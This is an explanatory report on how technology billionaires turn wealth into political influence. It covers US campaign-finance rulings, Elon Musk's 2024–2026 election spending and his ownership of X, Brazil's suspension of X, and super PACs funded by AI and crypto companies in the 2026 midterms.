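# The political power of technology billionaires, and how far elections, courts and bribery laws limit it

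## How private wealth becomes political power, and what is meant to limit it

Technology billionaires are people who made a billion dollars or more by founding, running or investing in technology companies, from search engines and social networks to rockets, artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. On 1 December 2026, eight of the world's ten richest people had made their money in technology, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), a report on the *Forbes* ranking. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, led with $890 billion. Jeff Bezos of Amazon followed with $377 billion, then Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, each with more than $200 billion. The eight together held about $2.45 trillion. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 3,302 billionaires worldwide, with a combined wealth of $19.7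 trillion. On a rough comparison of the two counts, the eight men owned about an eighth of all billionaire wealth.

Most of this wealth consists of shares, so it rises and falls with their prices. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, put Musk's wealth above $1 trillion in October. In November, a fall in Nvidia's share price cost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, $44 billion and his place among the ten richest. But even one ten-thousandth of a fortune of $890 billion is $89 million, enough to dominate most elections to Congress.

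### The routes from wealth to power

The most visible way to turn wealth into political power is to spend on elections, either on candidates or on ballot measures. By October 2026, Brin had put $102 million into the campaign against a proposed California tax on billionaires. Lobbying targets people already in office. Its first benefit is access, the chance to make one's case to a decision-maker in person, though this does not guarantee a favorable decision. AI companies and their investors have lobbied Congress and the White House to override state AI laws. Some rich people take public office themselves, as Musk did in 2025 when he became the public leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created by executive order.

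Owning a platform or another company can bring political power without any contact with government. Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and now sets the rules for what its users see. Giving gifts to officials is the crudest route to political power and the one most likely to end in prison. South Korean courts convicted Lee Jae-yong, the heir to Samsung, of bribing the country's president.

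In practice, these routes to political power overlap. Someone who has paid for a president's campaign will find it easier to get a meeting or a government job. The law mostly regulates each route separately, which is partly why a donor can follow every rule and still gain a great deal of influence.

### The checks

Voters can defeat a candidate or ballot measure no matter how much a billionaire has spent, which is a more direct check than any court order or statute. But they cannot vote out a presidential adviser or the owner of a social network. They also vote only on fixed dates, usually choosing between two candidates who differ in many ways besides who funded them.

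Legislatures can tax fortunes, write ethics rules, reject bills that donors want and question officials under oath. Their weakness as a check is that the members who would have to tighten the rules on money won their seats under the existing rules. Courts can also strike down laws that legislatures pass.

Courts can convict people of crimes, and they can halt an official act that breaks the law if someone with a legal right to sue brings a case. But they often rule after the damage is done, and they cannot strike down a lawful policy merely because a donor wanted it. American courts have also removed many of the limits that legislatures placed on money in politics.

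Campaign committees must report who gave them money, so journalists can compare donations with the decisions that followed. Publicity may shame people or cost them votes, but it does not prohibit the donations or the decisions. Donors who give through non-profit groups can also sometimes keep their names out of the reports.

Bribery law carries the heaviest penalties but covers the narrowest range of conduct. It prohibits exchanging something of value, which can be a campaign contribution, for a specific use of official power. Prosecutors have to prove this exchange, known as a quid pro quo, and the Supreme Court has narrowed what counts as one. A donor who gives a fortune without asking for anything specific, and later gets a sympathetic hearing from officials, has not committed bribery.

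Campaign-finance law is supposed to cap political money in advance, so that nobody has to prove a deal between donor and politician later. How far it still does so depends on fifty years of Supreme Court rulings.

### Gifts capped, spending free

The modern rules date from 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Justice Elena Kagan recounted an episode that was especially important in prompting them in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the latest of the major rulings. President Nixon's administration had decided not to raise price supports for milk, but Nixon changed his mind after a meeting with industry leaders. He told his aides to have the dairymen reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign as a condition of announcing the increase. They agreed, and the contributions began to arrive. Congress responded by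 limiting what one person could give a federal candidate to $1,000 per election and by capping campaign spending.

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on campaign spending. It held that Congress may limit contributions because a large one can buy a favour, or appear to. The justices reasoned that a limit on spending restricts how much a person can say and how many people will hear it, because nearly every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. They also rejected equality as a justification, writing that restricting some speakers to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

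An independent expenditure is election spending made without coordination with the candidate it helps, and it has no cap. A coordinated expenditure is planned with the candidate or the campaign. When an individual or an outside group makes one, the law treats it as a gift, because paying a candidate's printer helps the candidate as much as giving the campaign the money. So from 1976 a rich person could buy unlimited adverts for a candidate, as long as he bought them on his own and didn't consult anyone on the campaign.

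### How super PACs came about

Two rulings in early 2010 meant that wealthy donors no longer had to act alone. In *Citizens United v. FEC* the Supreme Court ended the ban on companies and unions paying directly for campaign adverts. The case is famous for its treatment of companies, but it mattered more to billionaires that the Court found independent spending does not corrupt, or appear to corrupt. Because the Court treated this as a matter of law, nobody can rebut it with evidence about a particular donor.

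Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington applied the reasoning of *Citizens United* to contributions. SpeechNow.org was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent adverts, and the FEC (the Federal Election Commission, which administers these laws) held them to the ordinary limits on gifts to political committees. The agency argued that *Citizens United* concerned only spending, but the judges unanimously ruled against it. Chief Judge David Sentelle reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, the government has no anti-corruption reason to limit gifts to a group that does nothing else, according to Next TV's *D.C. Court Rules Campaign Contribution Limits On Individuals is Unconstitutional*. The court did uphold the duty to register and report donors. The Supreme Court declined to hear the group's appeal on that point, according to *SpeechNow.org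 v. Federal Election Commission* by the Institute for Justice, which represented the group.

The result was the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. It can take money from individuals, companies and unions, but it must name its donors and cannot give any of the money to a candidate.

| Where one person's money goes | Federal limit, 2025–2026 |
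|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general election |
| A state party committee | $10,000 a year |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year |
| A super PAC | None |
| The person's own uncoordinated adverts | None |

The candidate figure comes from Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a law firm's note to clients. Federal law bars a billionaire from giving a candidate $7,001 but allows the same billionaire to give $100 million to a super PAC that exists only to elect that candidate.

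Defenders of unlimited pooled spending have a good argument. If one person may speak about a candidate without limit, Wachob (2018) asks in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, on what ground could Congress stop two people, or hundreds, from doing it together? That is hard to answer for anyone who accepts *Buckley*, and pooling at least lets people of moderate means do what the very rich could already do alone. Critics mainly dispute the premise that money cannot corrupt a candidate if the spending is uncoordinated. A candidate knows who paid for the adverts and can be grateful without having discussed the script with them.

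Spending independently of a campaign has drawbacks for the donor. Lawyers at Covington point out that a super PAC has to guess how best to help, because the campaign isn't allowed to tell it. Broadcasters must also sell airtime to candidates at their lowest rate, and super PACs pay much more for the same slot.

### Only the quid pro quo counts

*Buckley* had also left in place a cap on the total a person could give to all federal candidates and parties combined, which was $123,200 in the 2013–2014 cycle. The Supreme Court struck it down in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014). Chief Justice Roberts's controlling opinion recognised preventing quid pro quo corruption or its appearance as the only legitimate purpose for limiting campaign money. Under that opinion, the government may not limit contributions to reduce donors' influence, their access to officials or the general gratitude officials feel toward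 them. Roberts considered these part of democracy, because people support candidates who share their views and expect them to be responsive once elected.

Many people object to large donors mainly because those donors are heard more than other people. The Supreme Court reads the First Amendment as barring Congress from limiting political money for that reason, and this is the central rule of American campaign-finance law today.

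On 30 June 2026 the Court applied the rule again, 6–3, in *NRSC v. FEC*. The law had capped how much political parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates. For 2026 the cap ranged from $65,300 in most House races to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate in the largest state. Two Republican committees and JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, had sued in 2022. By the time the case reached the Court, Vance was vice president and the government agreed with him, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the law. The Democratic Party's committees also defended it.

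Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the caps. He accepted that the government may stop donors from getting round the $3,500 limit by sending money through a party, but wrote that three safeguards already do this: the limit itself, earmarking rules that treat a gift to a party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it there, and the requirement that parties disclose what they receive and spend. He considered the caps, which restrict a party's own speech, a disproportionate fourth layer.

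He argued that most states let parties coordinate freely with state candidates, and that no evidence had emerged that this led to corruption. He also argued that the caps had helped to push money towards outside groups. In the 2024 cycle, PACs of all kinds raised $15.7 billion and the parties raised $2.7 billion.

Kagan's dissent, which Justices Sotomayor and Jackson joined, describes how one large cheque can now benefit a candidate. A presidential candidate sets up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the party's fifty state committees. A donor may give it the sum of their separate limits, $7,000 plus $44,300 plus fifty times $10,000, or $551,300. The state parties then pass their shares to the national party, often within a day. Until the ruling, the party could spend very little of this on the candidate's own bills. Now it can pay for the adverts, the rent and the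 catering, which in effect raises the $7,000 limit about eighty times over. The donor never needs to say where the money should go, so the earmarking rules never apply, and disclosure will show the cheque but not any promise made in return.

Roberts had dismissed much the same scenario in 2014 as "divorced from reality". Kagan replied that Kamala Harris and Donald Trump had both run such committees in 2024, and that each committee took the maximum party contributions from multiple donors.

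Both sides accept the $3,500 limit and the need to protect it. They disagree about a donor who expects his money to reach a candidate but never says so. Kavanaugh does not consider an expectation a deal, and he noted that bribery law covers actual deals. Kagan thinks the limits exist because actual deals are so hard to prove. Her argument about the mechanics seems stronger, since the majority does not dispute her sum and relies mainly on the donor losing control of the money once the party has it. The record in the states is evidence for the majority, but it is weaker than it looks because an unspoken bargain would leave little to find. The watchdog group CREW (2025) had given the Court contrary examples, including a $500,000 gift "for the reelection of Rob Portman", a Republican senator from Ohio.

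The ruling did not raise the limits on what donors can give a party, and it left in place the ban on coordination by individuals and super PACs, as Akin's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, another law firm's summary, confirms. It therefore adds only modestly to what the very richest donors can do. Half a million dollars to a party is little compared with what they can give a super PAC, but it can pay for help that the candidate has planned, which a super PAC cannot offer. Republican strategists quickly saw the advantage. In a memo quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*, their Senate campaign committee told campaigns to let it pay for polling, data modelling and large advertising buys.

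Courts may strike down more limits. Lawyers at Covington expect challenges to the caps on what parties give candidates directly, and perhaps to the caps on what individuals give parties. They also think the decision weakens the ban on gifts to super PACs by federal contractors. The ban applies to a contracting company but not to its owner, who may already give super PACs as much of his own money as he likes. If the ban ends, a company that sells rockets or software to the government could fund the election of the people who sign its contracts.

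## Elon Musk's election spending and his ownership of X

Musk owns SpaceX, which sells rocket launches to the American government. The ban on political donations by government contractors has not stopped him from spending his own money on three elections. The presidential candidate he backed in 2024 won, but his candidate for a Wisconsin court seat in 2025 lost, as did the Republican he backed most heavily in the 2026 midterms. He gave more in the midterms than any other American donor has given in one election cycle. Only Michael Bloomberg has spent more, on his own presidential campaign in 2020.

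### 2024: America PAC and the $1 million cheques

Musk spent about $291 million on Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026). He spent mainly through America PAC, a super PAC he founded that year. It spent more than $260 million to help elect Trump, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026), much of it on paying people to knock on doors in swing states. Super PACs may not plan their adverts with a candidate, but in March 2024 the Federal Election Commission advised that door-to-door canvassing fell outside that rule. America PAC could therefore agree with the Trump campaign on which voters to visit, and Musk could fund work that a campaign would normally pay for with donations of $3,300 or less.

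On 19 October 2024 Musk announced that every day until the election, America PAC would give $1 million to someone who had signed its petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Only registered voters in seven swing states could enter. Federal law makes it a crime to pay people to register or to vote. America PAC was paying for signatures, which is legal, but the prize also gave unregistered supporters in those states a reason to register. News outlets reported that the Justice Department had warned the PAC in a letter that the scheme might be illegal.

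The first challenge to reach a judge relied on a different law. Larry Krasner, Philadelphia's Democratic district attorney, sued in state court, arguing that the giveaway was an illegal lottery. A lottery requires chance, and Musk had said that the PAC would pick winners at random. At a hearing the day before the election, his lawyers told Judge Angelo Foglietta that chance played no part, because the PAC chose the winners in advance as suitable spokespeople. Foglietta refused to stop the giveaway.

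Musk won by admitting that his announcement had been wrong. An Arizona woman who had signed the petition then sued him and the PAC, claiming that they had tricked signers into handing over personal details. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss her case, but the election was nine months past and the suit could no longer affect it.

### Wisconsin, April 2025

Wisconsin's Supreme Court election on 1 April 2025 would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the court's majority. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. Tesla was suing the state at the time over a law that stops carmakers from owning dealerships, and the case could have reached the court. Musk also gave two voters cheques for $1 million each at a rally in Green Bay. The state's attorney general had sued to stop the payments, but the Wisconsin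 Supreme Court declined to take the case.

The liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by ten points, five months after Trump carried the state by less than one point. She had rich donors too, and the race cost about $100 million, a record for an American judicial election. Musk had by then become the public leader of DOGE, and Democrats campaigned against him almost as much as against Schimel.

In May 2025 Musk said that he would do "a lot less" political spending and added, "I think I've done enough." According to Stanciuc's *I've done enough* (2026), he and Trump quarrelled openly in June over the president's main domestic bill but had mostly reconciled by the autumn. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Said He'd Stop Political Spending* puts the pause in his giving at two months.

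### Texas and the 2026 midterms

Musk had given at least $90 million towards the midterms by the end of June 2026, according to *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026). He gave at least $276 million more between July and early October, a figure his super PAC's spokesman confirmed to Colvin (2026) in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*.

Most of the new money went to the Texas Senate race. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, had Trump's endorsement and beat the sitting senator, John Cornyn, by nearly 28 points in the Republican runoff in May. Cornyn had warned that Republicans might have to spend $150 million to $200 million to hold the seat if Paxton was the nominee. By early September the Democrat, James Talarico, a 37-year-old state legislator and seminarian, had raised $72 million to Paxton's $16.8 million, according to *James Talarico wasn't born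 the last time a Democrat won* (Gioino, 2026). Musk's team had contacted Republicans in late August to discuss what *Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026) calls a train wreck that they all saw coming.

Musk gave the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, $75 million on 9 September and $83 million on 23 September. The day after each donation, the fund moved nearly the same amount to a new entity called Texas PAC. Super PACs may freely make such transfers. Anyone who looked up Texas PAC's donors would have found the Senate Leadership Fund, and would have needed the fund's own report to find Musk. The *New York Times* first reported the story on 12 October, a few days before the reports were due. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) then described the Texas side in *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans’ massive rescue mission*.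 By then, almost five weeks had passed since Musk's first donation, and election day was three weeks away.

The *Times* estimated that Musk spent about $212 million supporting Paxton, including America PAC's work in Texas and a $10 million gift to Lone Star Liberty PAC, a pro-Paxton group.

### Why the counts run from $110 million to $515 million

Federal records list slightly more than $110 million in gifts under Musk's own name up to mid-October. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, put his total at $445.5 million. About three-quarters of that total therefore came through other channels.

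Musk makes some of his political donations through the Elon Musk Revocable Trust. He can change or cancel the trust at any time, so the money is his even though the trust is listed as the donor. He also gives through United States of America Inc., which *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) describes as a nonprofit group that he controls. Analysts can add its gifts to his because they know who runs it. If he gives to a nonprofit that someone else runs, the public may never learn of it, and the *Times* says he made such "dark money" donations in this cycle.

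The remaining differences come from the dates covered and the government records each analyst used. Gioino (2026), in *After topping 2024’s donor list*, counted only gifts to federal groups since May 2025. The *Times* started on 1 January 2025 and also included state records and filings with the Internal Revenue Service. According to Porter (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*, CNBC then found $40.9 million in later reports.

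| Count of Musk's 2026 giving | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal records, his own name | just over $110 million | Individual gifts to mid-October |
| Gioino | $427 million | Federal groups since May 2025 |
| OpenSecrets | $445.5 million | Outside groups, including gifts from his trust and nonprofit, to 14 October |
| *New York Times* | $474 million | Federal, state and tax filings since January 2025 |
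| CNBC | $515 million | Gifts up to and just after the election |

The last total does not appear to subtract the $20 million that America PAC refunded to Musk after the election. Subtracting it would bring the total down to about $495 million.

Musk gave America PAC $216 million, but by 23 October it had spent only $71 million in support of Republican candidates, according to van Brugen (2026), in *Musk’s Mind-Blowing Cash Splurge to Rescue Trump Revealed*. Adding the two figures would count the same dollars twice.

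### How much it cost him

Van Brugen put Musk's fortune at $909.8 billion in late October. The Federal Reserve's survey of household finances put the wealth of the median American family at $192,900 in 2022, the latest year it covers. Applying Musk's share to that family gives:

$445 million ÷ $909.8 billion = 0.000489, or about one two-thousandth

0.000489 × $192,900 ≈ $94

Using the later total of $515 million and the December fortune of $890 billion, the equivalent for a family is $112. By either calculation, the largest donation effort by a non-candidate in American history took about the same share of Musk's wealth as one restaurant meal takes of a family's.

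The comparison is rough, because a family keeps much of its wealth in its home, while Musk keeps most of his in shares, which he cannot sell in bulk without lowering their price. But it probably overstates what he gave up, since a family would notice $94 missing, whereas an ordinary day's trading could have cost Musk as much as he spent on the election. A $94 donation also has no effect on an election. Matching Musk would take 4.7 million median families, each giving the same share of their wealth.

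### The other large donors

Musk gave nearly three times as much as the next largest donors, the packaging-supply billionaires Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, who gave $150 million, mostly to Republican causes. By Mesa's figures, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116.4 million, and the financier Jeff Yass $110.4 million. On the Democratic side, George Soros and his son Alexander gave $103.4 million and Bloomberg $84.8 million. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $41.8 million, including $16.5 million towards electing Talarico.

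The *Times* found that twenty individuals gave more than $2 billion to federal races in the cycle, and Al Jazeera put the total from the fifty largest donors at almost $2.8 billion. OpenSecrets calculated that 1% of donors supplied 98% of the money given to outside groups. Common Dreams' *Led by Elon Musk, 515 Superrich People Have Donated $4.2 Billion* (2026) reports that super PACs had raised $4.2 billion by late October. The 515 people gave at most about $3 billion of this, rather than the full sum in the headline, because the article attributes to them 73% of what individuals, companies and nonprofits gave.

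Republican-leaning donors gave $880 million in the first half of 2026 and Democratic-leaning donors gave $290 million, according to a *Washington Post* count that Lake cites. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Cameron that the midterms showed "the collapse of campaign finance law". A defender of the system would reply that these gifts were legal, most are on the public record, and voters were still free to ignore the adverts.

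### What a losing bet shows

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Talarico beat Paxton, whom Musk had backed, and became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Governor Greg Abbott, to whom Musk had given $5 million or more, lost to Gina Hinojosa. Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost, according to a BBC count that Porter cites. Musk's record looks better in that count than it would if candidates were weighted by how much he spent on them, because a House member in a safe seat counts as much as Paxton.

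Talarico said his win showed that "Texas is not for sale" (CBS News, *Talarico says his Texas Senate win sends message to Elon Musk*, 2026). The result partly supports him, since Trump had won the state by 13.7 points two years earlier and more than $200 million in spending did not keep the seat Republican.

Nobody can observe how Paxton would have done without Musk's money. Republicans also lost Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Maine, so voters were turning against the party well beyond Texas. Talarico would win by 1.3 points if the swing against Republicans in Texas were 15 points and Musk's money had no effect, and also if the swing were 18 points and the money gained Paxton three. These numbers are invented, but the real result has the same ambiguity. Musk expressed similar uncertainty at the DealBook Summit in November, where he said that he felt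 "pretty foolish", then added that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". He also said that he would spend less if he could do it again, and that he was not MAGA. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he is not MAGA after spending millions* (2026) led with the last remark.

Paxton's own troubles make the result even harder to interpret. The Texas House impeached him in 2023 on bribery and corruption allegations, and the state Senate acquitted him. He never agreed to debate Talarico, and Cornyn called him lazy and would not raise money for him. Musk spent money on the race because Paxton's campaign was already failing, so the failure should not be blamed on the money.

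In most races, comparing spending with results makes money look more effective than it is. The higher-spending candidate wins about nine in ten House races and eight in ten Senate races, but two former Democratic campaign officials told Lake that this is largely because donors pick likely winners. Maggie Paulin, of a Republican consulting firm, makes a similar point in an op-ed that Lake cites. Christopher Lee, who used to direct regional politics for the Democrats' House campaign committee, said that his party paid for races because they were already competitive. For both reasons, the result of a race is weak evidence of what the money achieved. That includes 2024, when Trump's victory made Musk's $291 million look very well spent.

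Experiments are a better guide, because researchers can choose at random who gets a leaflet or a visit. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for was zero. They found exceptions, mostly when campaigns reached voters long before election day or when voters could not choose by party, as in a primary. Other experiments show that visiting supporters at home can get some to vote who otherwise would not have.

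On this evidence, Musk spent the most where it was least likely to work. He paid for late advertising in a high-profile race between a Republican and a Democrat, where total advert spending passed $500 million. Outside groups backing Paxton accounted for about $239 million of that, so Texans were seeing many adverts from both sides. America PAC's efforts to turn out Republicans were more likely to help, though nobody has published an estimate of their effect.

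His losses in the Wisconsin court race and Kentucky's Republican Senate primary are harder to blame on a bad year for Republicans in November 2026. In Kentucky, he gave $10 million in January to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, but Andy Barr won the nomination and went on to win the seat.

The money may also have backfired. Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, a law professor at Stetson University, told Cameron that this can happen when voters see big spending as an attempt to buy an election. Talarico told crowds that the seat did not belong to Musk. But Mesa reports that Talarico's campaign did not set out to run against Musk, and that many Texans still admire him as an entrepreneur.

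Large donors help to set the agenda whoever wins, according to a political-spending expert cited in *He basically gets to steer a political party* (Rogelberg, 2026). A party that relied on Musk for its field campaign in Texas has an obvious reason to listen to him before 2028. This seems more plausible than the idea that a man with $890 billion changed his mind after losing $500 million, particularly as he made much the same promise in 2025.

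Some of his opponents alleged a more specific return. Talarico accused Musk of trying to buy a state park in South Texas, but offered no evidence of a deal exchanging political support for land, and Abbott said that no vote on a sale was imminent. Hinojosa sued for more than 1,000 pages of unredacted messages between Abbott's office and Musk. A county judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold, so the public does not yet have the messages.

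Losing has consequences for Musk beyond the money he donated, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump. Trump has said he would protect Musk.

### X and its feed

Musk's political donations eventually appear in public filings, but campaign-finance reports put no dollar value on his use of X, which he bought for $44 billion. During the Texas campaign, he used it to tell his followers that the "fate of Texas and America" depended on Paxton. A larger question is what X shows to people who don't follow him.

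X offers users a chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, labelled "For you", which ranks posts by what X predicts will hold their attention and mixes in accounts they do not follow. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), tested whether the choice of feed changes people's politics. In 2023 they recruited almost 5,000 active American users and randomly assigned each to one feed for seven weeks. They surveyed participants before and after, and examined what appeared in their feeds and which accounts they followed.

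Some participants already used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed spent more time on X and became more conservative on several questions than similar users who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, crime and inflation. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably, and more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Users who moved in the other direction showed no comparable change.

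The explanation seems to be that the algorithm changed whom people follow. It showed users more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and users who saw those posts began following conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. This may also explain why earlier experiments that switched Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic to the chronological feed found no effect on political attitudes, since those users had already spent years with the algorithm.

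Switching feeds in either direction did not change which party people said they belonged to or how much they disliked the other party. The researchers did not measure votes. Most X users were already on the algorithmic feed, so the people who switched to it were a minority who had avoided it, and they may be unusual. The experiment also does not show that Musk ordered the tilt. An algorithm designed only to maximize engagement could produce the same result if conservative posts attract more replies, and the data come from a year before he endorsed Trump. However, he could change the ranking whenever he wished, and no American law would require him to disclose the change.

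Even so, shifts of five to seven points are much larger than the near-zero effects experiments usually find for campaign adverts. If the shifts last, Musk's ownership of X may affect American politics more than the $200 million he spent on Texas.

### Brazil suspends X

A court can shut a platform down in its country, as Brazil's Supreme Court did to X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes was investigating what he called digital militias, networks accused of spreading falsehoods and attacking democratic institutions, and had ordered X to block some accounts. In April Musk promised to reactivate blocked accounts, and Moraes opened an investigation into him. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative.

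The closure gave Moraes his immediate ground for blocking X, because Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating in the country to have a representative there who can answer to its courts. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. When it did not, he ordered internet providers on 30 August to block X across the country until the company appointed a representative, obeyed the earlier orders and paid its fines. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, a tool that hides where a user is connecting from. Three days later a panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the suspension.

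Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, and used money from them to pay towards X's fines. By late September X had blocked the disputed user accounts, named a representative and agreed to pay its fines. Moraes restored access to X on 8 October, after 39 days. Cameron quotes David Nemer, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, as saying that Musk "went to war with the Supreme Court in 2024 and lost".

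Musk called Moraes a dictator and the orders censorship, and there are serious arguments on his side. About 20 million Brazilians lost a place to speak and read the news because of a dispute they had no part in. Many of the orders were secret, so the public could not judge whether the posts were unlawful. Blocking a whole account also blocks its owner's future lawful posts, and American courts would almost certainly strike down such an order as a prior restraint. One judge also ran the inquiry, issued the orders and punished the company for defying them.

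Moraes's defenders answer that X could have obeyed the orders while appealing, as other companies do, and that the four other justices on the panel agreed with him. X had also complied with government demands to block accounts in India and Turkey, where Musk said the company had to follow local law. Musk replied that Moraes's orders broke Brazilian law, but that is for Brazil's courts to decide. Requiring X to appoint a representative seems easy to defend, since without one a court cannot enforce its orders against the company. The fines on ordinary users are much harder to justify, and so is taking Starlink's money, because Starlink had other shareholders and had not broken the orders to X.

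The court's orders covered only particular accounts. X obeyed them, and Musk remained free to rank posts as he liked and to take sides. He later showed support for the movement of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, whose son Flávio lost the October 2026 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Nemer argues that the Trump administration's pressure on Brazil on behalf of American platforms helped Lula's government by making platform regulation a question of national sovereignty.

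## Super PACs funded by AI and crypto companies in the 2026 midterms

While Musk spent mainly to elect Republicans, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence companies, along with their executives and investors, funded super PACs that support candidates of either party who share their views on regulation. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, tracks this spending through federal filings. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), these groups had spent $249.5 million on federal races by election day, with $170.5 million from crypto groups, up from about $130 million in 2024, and $79 million from AI groups.

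### Who pays for them

Each of the three federal networks has one arm for Republican races and another for Democratic ones, so voters can rarely tell from the name on an advert which industry paid for it.

| Network | Republican arm | Democratic arm | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Defend American Jobs | Protect Progress | Elect members of Congress who favour the crypto industry's bills |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Think Big | Light AI regulation under one national standard |
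| Public First | Defending Our Values | Jobs and Democracy | Stronger AI safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without them |
| Meta's committees | None (state races) | None (state races) | Oppose state lawmakers who support AI regulation |

Fairshake, a network of crypto-funded super PACs, set the pattern in 2024. By the end of March 2026 it had received $48.5 million from Ripple, a crypto payments company, and $33 million from the exchange Coinbase, according to *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) by Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on corporate political money. Most of the network's spending went through its Republican arm. *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026), by PaidForPolitics, uses filings to 11 November and lists $105 million from that arm, Defend American Jobs, and $30.3 million from Protect Progress.

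Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake's design. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, is a leader of both groups. Public Citizen says that $50 million of Leading the Future's money came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in both crypto and AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, which is probably the same money. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' politics, though the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, helped start the group.

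In February 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the Public First network's super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of those super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. But in the second quarter Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and that PAC spent heavily on a New York primary. The nonprofit has other donors, whom it need not name, so the transfer does not prove that anyone broke Anthropic's condition. A restricted gift can still help pay for an election campaign if it covers costs that the group would otherwise have met from its unrestricted money.

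Each AI network presents itself as a response to the other. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while its opponents spent heavily, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that Leading the Future was itself a reaction to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Both networks back some form of regulation, and both let people with a commercial stake in the rules spend millions to influence who writes them. It is hard to see why that would be a problem in only one case.

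Meta is spending $65 million on state elections through super PACs, mainly in Texas and California. It also funds a California committee jointly with Google. These groups file with state authorities, so White's $249.5 million total and other counts of federal spending exclude them.

### Safe winners and one warning

Industry groups rarely have the money or the need to change who controls Congress. They only need enough members to vote with them on a few bills. Fairshake spends small amounts supporting many likely winners and occasionally runs a very large campaign against an opponent of the industry.

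Crypto groups' large campaign in 2024 was against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was a prominent critic of crypto. They spent $40.1 million on the race, and Brown lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. Fairshake claimed credit, and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Trump won Ohio by about 11 points, so Brown might well have lost anyway, but Armstrong's warning could still influence other members of Congress if they believed the money had beaten him.

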